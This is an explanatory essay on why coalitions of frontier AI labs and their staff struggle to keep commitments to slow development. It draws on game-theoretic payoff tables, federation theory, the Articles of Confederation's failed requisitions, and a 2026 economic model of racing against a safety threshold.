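# How coalitions of AI labs and safety staff hold together or come apart when members' interests differ

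## What are these coalitions, and what does cohesion mean?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known in 2026 are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, capital, and a small pool of researchers. Since 2023 they have also tried to act together on safety, and so have groups of employees from different labs. Any party to these efforts can leave, and at times it would benefit from doing so.

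In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, as Martin recounts in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). They wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Hardly anyone in the industry thinks one company can do this alone. The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep comparable standards, and that pausing training of their most capable models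 in September had put them at a real competitive disadvantage. The same day Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Both companies have therefore slowed on their own for weeks at a time, but they still want rules that bind their rivals.

A coalition is a set of separate parties that agree to act together on some matter while each keeps the power to decide for itself. A federation is a standing coalition of organisations with a shared body that has little or no power to command them. A unitary actor is an organisation whose leaders can make decisions that all its parts must follow. OpenAI is a unitary actor with respect to its own training runs. When its leaders decided on a pause in September, training paused, but nobody had the authority to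 make Google pause too.

Cohesion is the degree to which members do what the coalition agreed when doing otherwise would serve them better in the short run. Defection means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep to it. Agreement is much easier to reach than cohesion. A lab that would have hired an outside auditor anyway shows no cohesion by hiring one after pledging to. Its cohesion is tested when the auditor wants to delay a launch. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in the Axios column *AI leaders beg*, found plenty of agreement among the labs but no new laws and no real enforcement.

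Even people who sign a letter may agree with it less than their signatures suggest. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the staff letter even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Conversely, a firm can dislike a rule and still follow it for years because breaking it would hurt the firm more.

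### Four coalitions

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and practices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

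The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary pledge, dated 29 September 2026 and signed by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Staff from different companies have also signed joint letters. In one, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a later count of 1,386.

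The Forum is a federation, and the Authority would be one. The Accord is looser, consisting of parallel promises and a commitment to meet regularly. The people who signed the letter took on no duties towards one another.

### Why restraint invites free riding

Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can shut others out of it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A lower risk of an AI disaster comes close to that. If Anthropic delays a model and the world becomes slightly safer, OpenAI's staff and shareholders are safer too, even though OpenAI has given up nothing. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

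In this example with made-up numbers, two labs each choose between pacing and racing. A lab that paces loses sales and its lead, which together are worth 4 units to it. It also makes the world safer, which is worth 3 units to each lab. If both pace, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only one paces, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, while the other gets 3 without giving anything up. Each cell of the table lists Lab A's result first.

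| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (3 against 2) or races (0 against −1). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 0, although each would have had 2 if both had paced. This prisoner's dilemma arises because a lab gives up more by pacing (4) than it gains from its own restraint (3), but less than the two labs together gain from that restraint (6).

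This is the usual picture of the AI race. Martin thinks the labs see their own position this way, and Axios describes it the same way in the title *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### When one lab's restraint is useless without the other's

The example changes if safety depends on the least careful lab, because a disaster at either one would hit both. Each lab still gives up 4 by pacing, but one lab's restraint now achieves nothing while the other races, and restraint by both is worth 6 to each.

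| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **Lab A races** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

The reward for joint pacing is still 2 each, but a lab now does better to pace if it expects its rival to pace (2 against 0), and to race if it expects its rival to race (0 against −4). Game theorists call this the assurance game, or the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only together while each can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. Either both labs pace or both race, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both to race.

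*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt (a "trust dilemma", in its terms), because racing is so dangerous that each side would rather hold back if the other did. That argument concerns states, whose survival is at stake. It applies less easily to companies, which can earn a great deal of revenue from a few months' lead. With that revenue added to the table, a lab that races alone and takes customers worth 1 gets 1, which is still less than the 2 from joint pacing, so the game remains a stag hunt. If the customers are worth 3, the lab does better by racing alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Much of the dispute over which game the labs are playing is therefore about how much revenue a lab would gain by racing alone.

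The answer may also differ by subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems a reasonable first guess for the labs, since a lab that adopts a shared format for reporting incidents loses little to a rival that ignores it, but may lose a lot by going six months without a new model.

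### Different games need different remedies

In the stag hunt, a lab races because it lacks confidence that the other lab will pace. Suppose Lab A thinks Lab B will pace with probability p. Pacing then gives A an average payoff of 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4, and racing gives it 0, so A should pace if p is above two thirds. Anything that raises p past that point can move both labs from the bad outcome to the good one without payments or punishment.

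In the prisoner's dilemma, being more confident that B will pace doesn't give A a reason to pace. If B paces with probability p, A can expect 3p − 1 from pacing and 3p from racing, so racing is better by 1 even when A is certain that B will pace. Changing the payoffs can make pacing the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5 on racing, A would get 1.5 instead of 3 from racing against a lab that paces, and −1.5 instead of 0 from racing against a lab that races, so pacing would be better in both cases. A penalty of 0.5 would be too small to change either lab's choice. Rewards for pacing work just as well if they are large enough. Such penalties and rewards are selective incentives, meaning they reach only those who do, or do not, contribute to the common aim.

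Askell and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, all of which correspond to quantities in the tables. High trust is a high p, and the other four are payoffs: a large gain when both cooperate (shared upside), a small loss for a lab that cooperates alone (low exposure), a small gain for a lab that exploits the other's cooperation (low advantage), and a bad result when nobody cooperates (shared downside).

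The proposals of 2026 contain both kinds of remedy, often without separating them. Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, which he presents as the key to verifying any promise to pace. OpenAI has begun publishing its record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so that labs have a common way to measure progress. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, said he signed the staff letter because it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. All three measures help if the labs are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they mostly help labs catch a defector whom nobody can then punish.

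By November Amodei also wanted incentives to change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined federal legislation, because he thinks only law can secure universal compliance. He also described a milder incentive that he thinks already works. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice swayed them, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this "race to the top" works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a bad trade-off, because he thinks even Anthropic's standard falls far short of what is needed.

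None of the four coalitions has fined a member. Companies that penalised one another for moving too fast might also face problems under competition law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes worry inside the labs that even much milder forms of collaboration could draw antitrust scrutiny.

### Where members' interests part

Both tables give the two labs identical payoffs, but real members differ, and the one with the strongest temptation can decide the outcome for all. Suppose that in the stag hunt Lab A gains 1 by racing alone and Lab B gains 3. A would pace if B did, but B will race whatever A does. A will therefore race too, and reassuring A will not help.

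Beliefs about risk may divide members most deeply, because they determine whether members see any reason to cooperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which each player gets 2 per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. With those payoffs alone, both players prefer racing together to holding back together, a game known as deadlock. A risk that builds up during the race and can wipe out a player's winnings can turn it into a dilemma. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety is therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster is above 9/68, or about 13 percent. Two leaders could sincerely put that risk at 5 percent and 30 percent, and they would then want opposite things from a coalition.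 Opinions vary at least as much inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models entirely, while Amodei holds that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

Labs' interests also depend on their market position. An agreed pace may suit the leading lab, which keeps its lead, but may look to the lab behind like a promise to stay second. Small firms have a different complaint, about the fixed costs of compliance. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the established firms they are supposed to restrain, because large labs can afford those costs and makers of small custom models cannot. He has a point about fixed costs, whatever Amodei's motives.

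Investors put the same kind of pressure on most labs, but more on some than on others. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. OpenAI was preparing its own offering when Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay it. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week the labs' leaders called for a slowdown, and he sees this as a strong incentive not to act on the call. Google can pay for its AI work from its established advertising business, which should leave it less exposed to a bad quarter of AI news.

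Governments are customers as well as regulators. Axios reports that US policymakers, like the labs, fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. A lab that earns much of its revenue from defence or intelligence agencies has to consider whether those agencies want it to slow down. A lab that sells mainly to consumers and businesses has less reason to consider this.

Staff have their own financial and career interests. Frontier labs pay their researchers partly in shares, so an employee who campaigns for a slower pace puts part of their own pay at risk, and the sums grow as a stock market listing approaches. Only a handful of companies do this work, and a reputation for causing trouble at one can follow an employee to the others. Staff members' influence also depends on their rank. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee of a frontier lab, alongside engineers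 several levels below him. He can order a delay at Anthropic, while an engineer who wants one can only argue for it, refuse the work or resign.

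## Why does a federation act less decisively than a single organisation?

The Frontier Model Forum can argue for a delay but cannot order its member companies to accept one, much as an engineer at Anthropic can argue for a delay but cannot order Amodei to accept it. In *Organizations and meta-organizations*, the sociologists Ahrne and Brunsson (2005) call a body whose members are organisations a meta-organisation. Most theories of organisation assume that the members are individual people, and they argue that meta-organisations need a somewhat different theory of how they form, handle conflict and change. Such bodies are common, and Berkowitz gives examples in *A Society of Meta-Organizations* ranging from Catalan fisheries committees to the International Whaling Commission.

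An organisation that joins a federation keeps more of its independence than a person who takes a job. An employee agrees to follow instructions during working hours and uses the employer's equipment, while a company in a federation keeps its own board, budget, staff and computers. A federation can still have some power over its members. According to Cropper and Bor's summary of the theory in *(Un)bounding the Meta-Organization*, meta-organisations have a centre of authority and ways of monitoring and sanctioning members. How far these reach depends largely on what the members allow.

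### Who decides

Suppose a federation has six members, as many as the White House Accord has corporate signatories, and each accepts a given proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If all six must agree, the proposal passes with probability 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, so most proposals fail even though each member would accept most of them. If four votes are enough, the proposal passes 90 percent of the time.

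Unanimity also gets harder as a body grows. If each of thirteen members again has a 0.8 chance of voting yes, a proposal that needs every vote passes about 5 percent of the time, while one that needs nine votes still passes 90 percent of the time. Unanimity is more likely in practice than these figures suggest, because members' votes are rarely independent. Companies that face the same market and read the same research tend to vote the same way.

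A voting rule also affects how strong a measure can be. Suppose the six members are choosing how long to delay their next models. Without an agreement there is no delay, and each member prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. A lab whose ideal is four weeks therefore prefers any delay shorter than eight weeks to no delay, and is indifferent at exactly eight.

| Member | A | B | C | D | E | F |
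|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal delay (weeks)** | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 26 |
| **Longest delay it accepts over none (weeks)** | 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 52 |

If decisions must be unanimous, the federation can delay for at most two weeks, because A blocks anything longer, even though the other five members want at least four weeks. This is a lowest-common-denominator outcome, in which the least willing member sets the limit for all. If any four members can decide, the delay settles between six and eight weeks, because four members would vote to lengthen a shorter delay and four would vote to shorten a longer one. The median is halfway between, at seven weeks.

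The others could get round A's veto by offering it something, perhaps computing time, in return for accepting a longer delay. The economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argues that parties will reach every deal that leaves them all better off if nothing hinders bargaining. Among rivals, one hindrance is that compensating A for its reluctance gives B a reason to sound more reluctant than it is.

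A single organisation reaches decisions more easily because it avoids the bargaining, but its decisions aren't necessarily more cautious, since they depend on whoever is in charge. All six labs would delay for one week if the head of A ran them, and for 26 weeks if the head of F did.

### Who commands

After a federation votes, someone still has to carry out the decision. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy and sell each piece of work on the market. He answered that finding prices and negotiating contracts is costly. An employee agrees to take direction within limits, so a manager can move them to another department without a new negotiation.

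Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea, added that a firm is its own court of last resort for most internal disputes. If two divisions disagree over who should have the computers, head office decides, and a judge will normally refuse to hear the case. Two separate companies share no head office, so they need a contract that a court will enforce. The Accord gives its signatories neither a shared head office nor a legally enforceable contract.

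A lab can fire a manager who ignores an order to delay a training run, and the lab keeps the computers. A federation would find the same decision harder to enforce, because a member company that ignores it can go ahead with the run on its own computers.

### Who holds the money

Shared work such as joint testing needs funding, and members can free ride on it just as they can on each other's restraint. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic account of this problem.

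Suppose a testing centre costs 10 a year and is worth 30 a year to six labs combined. If they benefit equally, each gains 5, so none will pay for the centre alone, although building it would leave the group 20 better off. If one lab instead receives 40 percent of the benefit, the centre is worth 12 to it, so it will pay the whole 10 if it must, and the others can free ride. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

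Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones, but Huq points out in *Does the Logic of Collective Action Explain Federalism Doctrine?* that Olson also thought it mattered whether members would notice one another's contributions. Six labs would notice at once if one of them failed to pay its share, but they might not notice if one trained a model in secret.

Huq doubts any simple rule about group size. A large group is more likely to include a few members with enough at stake to supply the shared good themselves, and voluntary bodies of US states have done better than the theory suggests. Every state belongs to the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws. Huq also describes how nine north-eastern states jointly capped carbon dioxide from power plants, even though everyone shares the climate benefit.

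### A federation without the power to tax

The United States began as a federation in this sense. The states ratified their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, in 1781 and replaced it in 1789. Under the Articles, Congress could not tax. It sent each state a requisition, which was a request for a set quota of men or money, and the state legislatures were left to levy the taxes (the clause is reproduced in Teaching American History's *Articles of Confederation*). The states had a duty to pay but faced no penalty if they didn't. *The Mystery of State Contribution* (Keith Dougherty, 2000) quotes Alexander Hamilton's argument that a law without a penalty amounts to "nothing more than advice or recommendation".

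The figures for soldiers in *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780* (Grubb, 2008) come from a 1790 report by the secretary of war.

| Year | Men Congress asked for | Men the states supplied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1777 | about 75,700 | 34,820 | 46% |
| 1778 | 44,892 | 32,899 | 73% |
| 1779 | about 41,800 | 27,699 | 66% |
| 1780 | about 41,800 | 21,015 | 50% |

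The figure for 1777 is uncertain because Grubb also gives a lower total quota for that year, 59,840 men, which would raise the share to 58 percent. Either way, Congress got far fewer men than it asked for during a war for the country's existence.

The evidence on money is less consistent. The states met roughly half of their quotas in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). An account from the period, in the archive Documenting the American South, reports that the states had so far paid only about $422,000, or 5 percent, of an $8 million requisition. That account covers only payments made up to that point and notes that South Carolina and Georgia had contributed supplies, so the two figures may differ partly in what they count and when. A textbook from Salt Lake Community College says the states paid less than a third of the tax revenue they owed.

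After the war, the states paid less of what Congress requested. Congress asked for $3 million in 1785, and the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*. The requisition of August 1786 brought in only 2 percent of the amount requested, according to Financial History (2015).

Poverty explains only part of this. In *The History of State Compliance* (2000), Dougherty finds that the states were better able to raise money at the end of the war but less willing to hand it over. In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (1999), Cain and Dougherty similarly find that during the uprising of 1786–87 in Massachusetts, the states had enough resources to fund a national army but withheld them, despite their common interest in order.

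### Why some states paid

More states contributed to Congress's requisitions than free riding alone would predict. When Dougherty applies Olson's theory to the requisitions in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2000), it implies that typically one state, or none, should have contributed. In *State Contributions and Private Interests* (2000), he tests an explanation based on private benefits. States were more likely to fill their quotas when the Continental army was near them, and when their own citizens held more of the public debt that the money would service. These benefits worked like selective incentives, although Congress had not designed all of them for that purpose.

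A later study of troop requisitions, *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009), compares two explanations from the 1780s of why states contributed troops. Federalists, who wanted a stronger central government, said that states contributed when the army protected their own interests. Anti-Federalists said that states contributed out of duty to the Union. With one caveat, the data fit the Federalist account better.

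According to Grubb's figures, Connecticut supplied an average of 85 percent of its quota of men between 1777 and 1780, Virginia 59 percent and North Carolina 22 percent. The southern states received little of Congress's spending in those years, because most of the fighting was further north. They raised soldiers but kept many at home. From 1775 to 1780 South Carolina provided 20,850 militiamen and 6,278 men for the Continental army, though militiamen often served only a few months.

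Self-interest doesn't explain everything here either. New England kept sending men after the war had moved to the middle states, which Grubb thinks may reflect revolutionary feeling or the business of supplying the army. A state could also meet one obligation and not another. Connecticut had a good record of sending men, but by 1784 it had returned none of its quota of Continental dollars, the paper money that Congress had issued and the states had promised to redeem. Massachusetts had returned all of its quota.

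Whether states paid also depended on what they expected other states to do. Oliver Ellsworth, a Connecticut delegate to the Constitutional Convention, said that some states paid at first and then stopped when they saw that they were carrying the whole burden. This resembles a stag hunt in which the hunters lose confidence in one another. Edmund Randolph of Virginia called other states' likely failure to pay a "pretext" for not paying. An outsider can't easily tell the two explanations apart, since a state that has lost confidence and a state that wants an excuse both withhold the money.

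Some economists think this history is too harsh on the Articles. Sobel (1999) argues that the states paid a larger share of what Congress requested than taxpayers paid of their state taxes at the time, or of early federal taxes under the new Constitution. *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* finds that from 1781 the states as a whole stayed ahead of Congress's schedule for returning the paper money, although individual states varied widely. Dougherty (2001) accepts in his reply, *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, that the states contributed sizeable resources. The remaining dispute is about whether they contributed enough to meet their common needs. A good collection rate by the standards of the day doesn't settle that, because it can still leave an army short of men.

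The private-benefit finding suggests that AI labs will contribute most readily to joint work that also protects them individually, such as warnings about attacks on their own systems. Pacing gives a lab much less individual protection, since most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

### Who can leave

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could already pass its most important measures with nine votes out of thirteen. It passed requisition after requisition, but the states didn't comply, so majority voting would not have solved the problem.

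Companies can go further and leave the federation. In the example of the six labs, suppose a majority has voted for a seven-week delay. Lab A, which wanted one week, leaves because zero weeks is closer to its preference than seven. Lab B, which wanted four, stays because seven is closer. This assumes that the other labs keep to the agreement whatever A and B do. When members are free to leave, each can refuse to be bound by a vote, whatever the voting rule. A's departure might also make the others less willing to stay, depending on how many members the agreement needs.

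The International Whaling Commission shows the limits of voting when members can opt out. In 1982 it adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by the required three-quarters majority. Norway exempted itself by using its right to object, and later resumed commercial whaling. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling. Most members kept to the ban, but the vote could not stop two of the members with the strongest reasons to break it.

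A federation can try to give its centre more power, but the members who benefit from a weak centre also vote on the change. In 1780 the New York Assembly wanted Congress to use the army against states that failed to meet their quotas, according to Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015). Congress later asked for a 5 percent tariff, which needed the consent of every state and never got it. In 1786 it considered charging late fees of 10 percent a year and collecting taxes itself, as the Tax Foundation recounts. These changes also required unanimity. The Constitution avoided that requirement by taking effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that ratified.

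### Single organisations are divided too

No organisation acts entirely as one. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm itself as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others with different goals. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

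Orders also lose force as they pass down a hierarchy. In Williamson's model, if each level carries out 90 percent of what the level above intended, only 59 percent of the leader's intention remains after five levels. If a chief executive announces a slower pace, research teams may move their effort to projects the announcement didn't cover.

Governments offer another comparison. Huq notes that a US federal bill can be blocked at a minimum of three points, the two houses of Congress and the president, and that committees add more. He argues that states may not always find it easier to act together through the national government than outside it.

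These are good reasons to treat "unitary" as a matter of degree, but a single organisation still differs from a federation. When a board loses a fight with its staff, the organisation still has one set of accounts and one set of computers, and whoever wins can direct both. When a federation's members fall out, each leaves with its own money and computers. The difference would shrink if a lab's researchers could take its models and computing power with them when they left, but at present they cannot lawfully do so.

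### When each form does better

Some writers defend a federation's slowness. National Review's *Constitutional Conundrums and Fiscal Follies* (2021) argues that the Articles of Confederation deliberately set high thresholds so that the national government would act only with overwhelming agreement, and that the states meanwhile took over much of the interest on the war debt. *The Articles of Confederation Show the Need for Direct Taxation?* (2009) likewise treats Congress's trouble in raising money as a useful check on central power. A small lab in a federation with Google and OpenAI could make the same case for a veto. The veto would let it block rules that only the largest members could afford, but would not protect small labs outside the federation.

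Members that keep their independence may still clash over shared policy. *National Conflict in a Federal System* (Gordon and Landa, 2020) models a system with two levels of government, in which regions have different preferences and affect one another. Conflict over national policy can be sharper in this federal system than in a unitary one, even when people's preferences about government are the same under both.

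A federation may also avoid mistakes that a single leader would make. Suppose each of six labs can tell a good safety proposal from a bad one 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | One leader decides | Four of six must agree | All six must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal passes** | 80% | 90% | 26% |
| **Bad proposal passes** | 20% | 1.7% | less than 0.01% |

On these assumptions, a majority vote of the six outperforms a single leader on both counts. A unanimity rule almost never lets a bad proposal through, but it rejects about three quarters of the good ones. The majority's advantage depends on the six judging independently, which leaders of rival labs may not do, because they share a commercial interest in believing that their models are safe. If all six make the same mistakes, their vote is no more accurate than one leader's decision.

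Whether cautious voting makes labs act cautiously depends on what happens when a vote fails. If labs may train whatever they like until they agree otherwise, a veto lets them keep racing. If nobody may train a larger model until the members approve it, a veto blocks the training, so the most cautious lab determines how fast they all proceed. But the labs would first have to agree to require approval, and the least cautious could refuse or leave.

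Variety in members' safety methods can sometimes increase risk. Suppose each method has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If six labs all use the same method, there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw, which would affect all six. If they use six different methods with independent flaws, the chance that at least one is flawed is 47 percent. Variety is still better for harms that a lab can survive and report, because the others can learn from the failure. But if one lab's failure could be disastrous for everyone, using six methods is worse than using one, unless the shared method is much weaker than the alternatives.

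Command is therefore most valuable when time is short and one holdout can spoil the result, as when a dangerous model has to be shut down within hours. A federation is better suited to work that draws on what different labs know and that members can revise later, such as a common test for dangerous capabilities. It can also gain some of the decisiveness of command if members give up a narrow power before they know who will want to defect. For instance, they could agree that a certain finding by an embedded evaluator triggers a fixed delay without another vote, and pay a deposit that they lose if they ignore the delay. Collecting the deposit in advance would avoid a weakness of the late fees that Congress considered in 1786, which it would have had to collect from states that were already refusing to pay.

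## When is restraint in the interest of two rival labs?

Even without a deposit, a rival can discourage a lab from racing by threatening to race in return. If that threat keeps both labs to an agreement, the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside authority compelling it. Game theorists have worked out fairly exact conditions for this, at least for two players.

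### The threat of a permanent race

Suppose two labs face a prisoner's dilemma every year, with these made-up payoffs (Lab A's result first).

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single year, a lab does better by racing than by holding back. Suppose both labs follow what game theorists call a grim trigger, where each holds back until the other races, then races forever.

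A lab values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, profit in two years at δ², and so on. This discount factor is lower when interest rates are high, and also when the game may end before the profit arrives. Keeping to the agreement is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good if

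3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, pacing is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9, while at δ = 0.3, pacing is worth 4.3 and cheating is worth 5.4.

Competition economists use the same reasoning to explain how firms keep prices high without an explicit deal. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, also get a threshold of 0.5 for two identical firms. They add that once one firm has cheated, retaliating must be in the other firm's own interest. Permanent racing meets that condition here, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But each lab then gets 1 a year instead of 3, so both would gain from forgiving a breach and returning to restraint. A lab that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

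At an interest rate of 10 percent, δ is about 0.91, so ordinary impatience would not stop two labs from cooperating. The bigger problem is a lab that expects the game to end. If one more year of racing might give it a lead that no rival could close, the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter it. Ivaldi and colleagues list innovation among the conditions that make collusion harder, and few industries innovate faster than AI. A larger prize also makes cooperation harder. If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival were 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75 for cooperation to hold.

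Even when δ, the weight each lab gives to future payoffs, is high enough to sustain restraint, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each lab expects the other to race, both will race, however patient they are.

### When cheating goes unseen

The calculation above assumes that a lab sees its rival cheat in one period and responds in the next. Suppose instead that cheating goes unseen for L periods. The cheat then collects 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards, which is worth

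5(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸ/(1 − δ).

Pacing is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᴸ, so the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 0.5.

| Periods before the rival responds (L) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest δ that sustains restraint** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Suppose a period is a month, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that the contest ends and there are no further profits. Ignoring interest, δ is 0.9. Restraint is possible with a lag of six months, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but not seven, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48.

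Sharing more information may not always help rivals keep an agreement. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* describes firms in illegal cartels that deliberately shared only coarse information about their sales, although they could have shared more and had no antitrust reason to hold back. One explanation is that a member can also use detailed figures to see when cheating would be most profitable.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

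The repeated game includes no disaster, and its payoffs never change. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh add both danger and progress, and examine when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Each of two firms chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past development, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and institutions' readiness, and it rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives,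 may grow with the frontier's distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development has no direct cost, and the firms discount future profits at rate r.

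Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait.

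### One case worked through

This example uses a flat hazard h, which is zero up to the threshold and the same at any distance above it, and sets r = 0.2, α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5. Time is in years, and values are in multiples of a lab's current annual profit.

If both labs pace along the threshold, they face no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β), or 0.05 a year. Pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05), or 6.7, to each lab. If both race, profits grow at 0.1 a year, but the labs must discount for the hazard of disaster, h, as well as for time. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.2 − 0.1 + h) to each lab, which is 8.3 at a hazard of 0.02, 6.7 at 0.05, and 5 at 0.10. Joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year.

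As in the prisoner's dilemma, this comparison shows which outcome both labs prefer, but not what either will do. That depends on how much a lab would earn by racing while the other paced. Calculating this requires separate values for α and β, so suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and the hazard is 0.10. If the rival kept pacing regardless, a lab would get 10 from racing, compared with 6.7 from pacing. If the rival saw the breach immediately and raced too, the lab would get only 5. Pacing is therefore stable only if the rival responds to a breach fast enough.

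In the basic model, each lab sees the other's capability immediately, so a lab that cheats can never get far ahead before its rival reacts. Under that assumption, pacing can be an equilibrium at the same level of hazard at which both labs prefer it. The model's exact cut-offs show that racing may also remain an equilibrium.

| Hazard | In this example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
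| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cut-offs apply to an "effective" hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising one.

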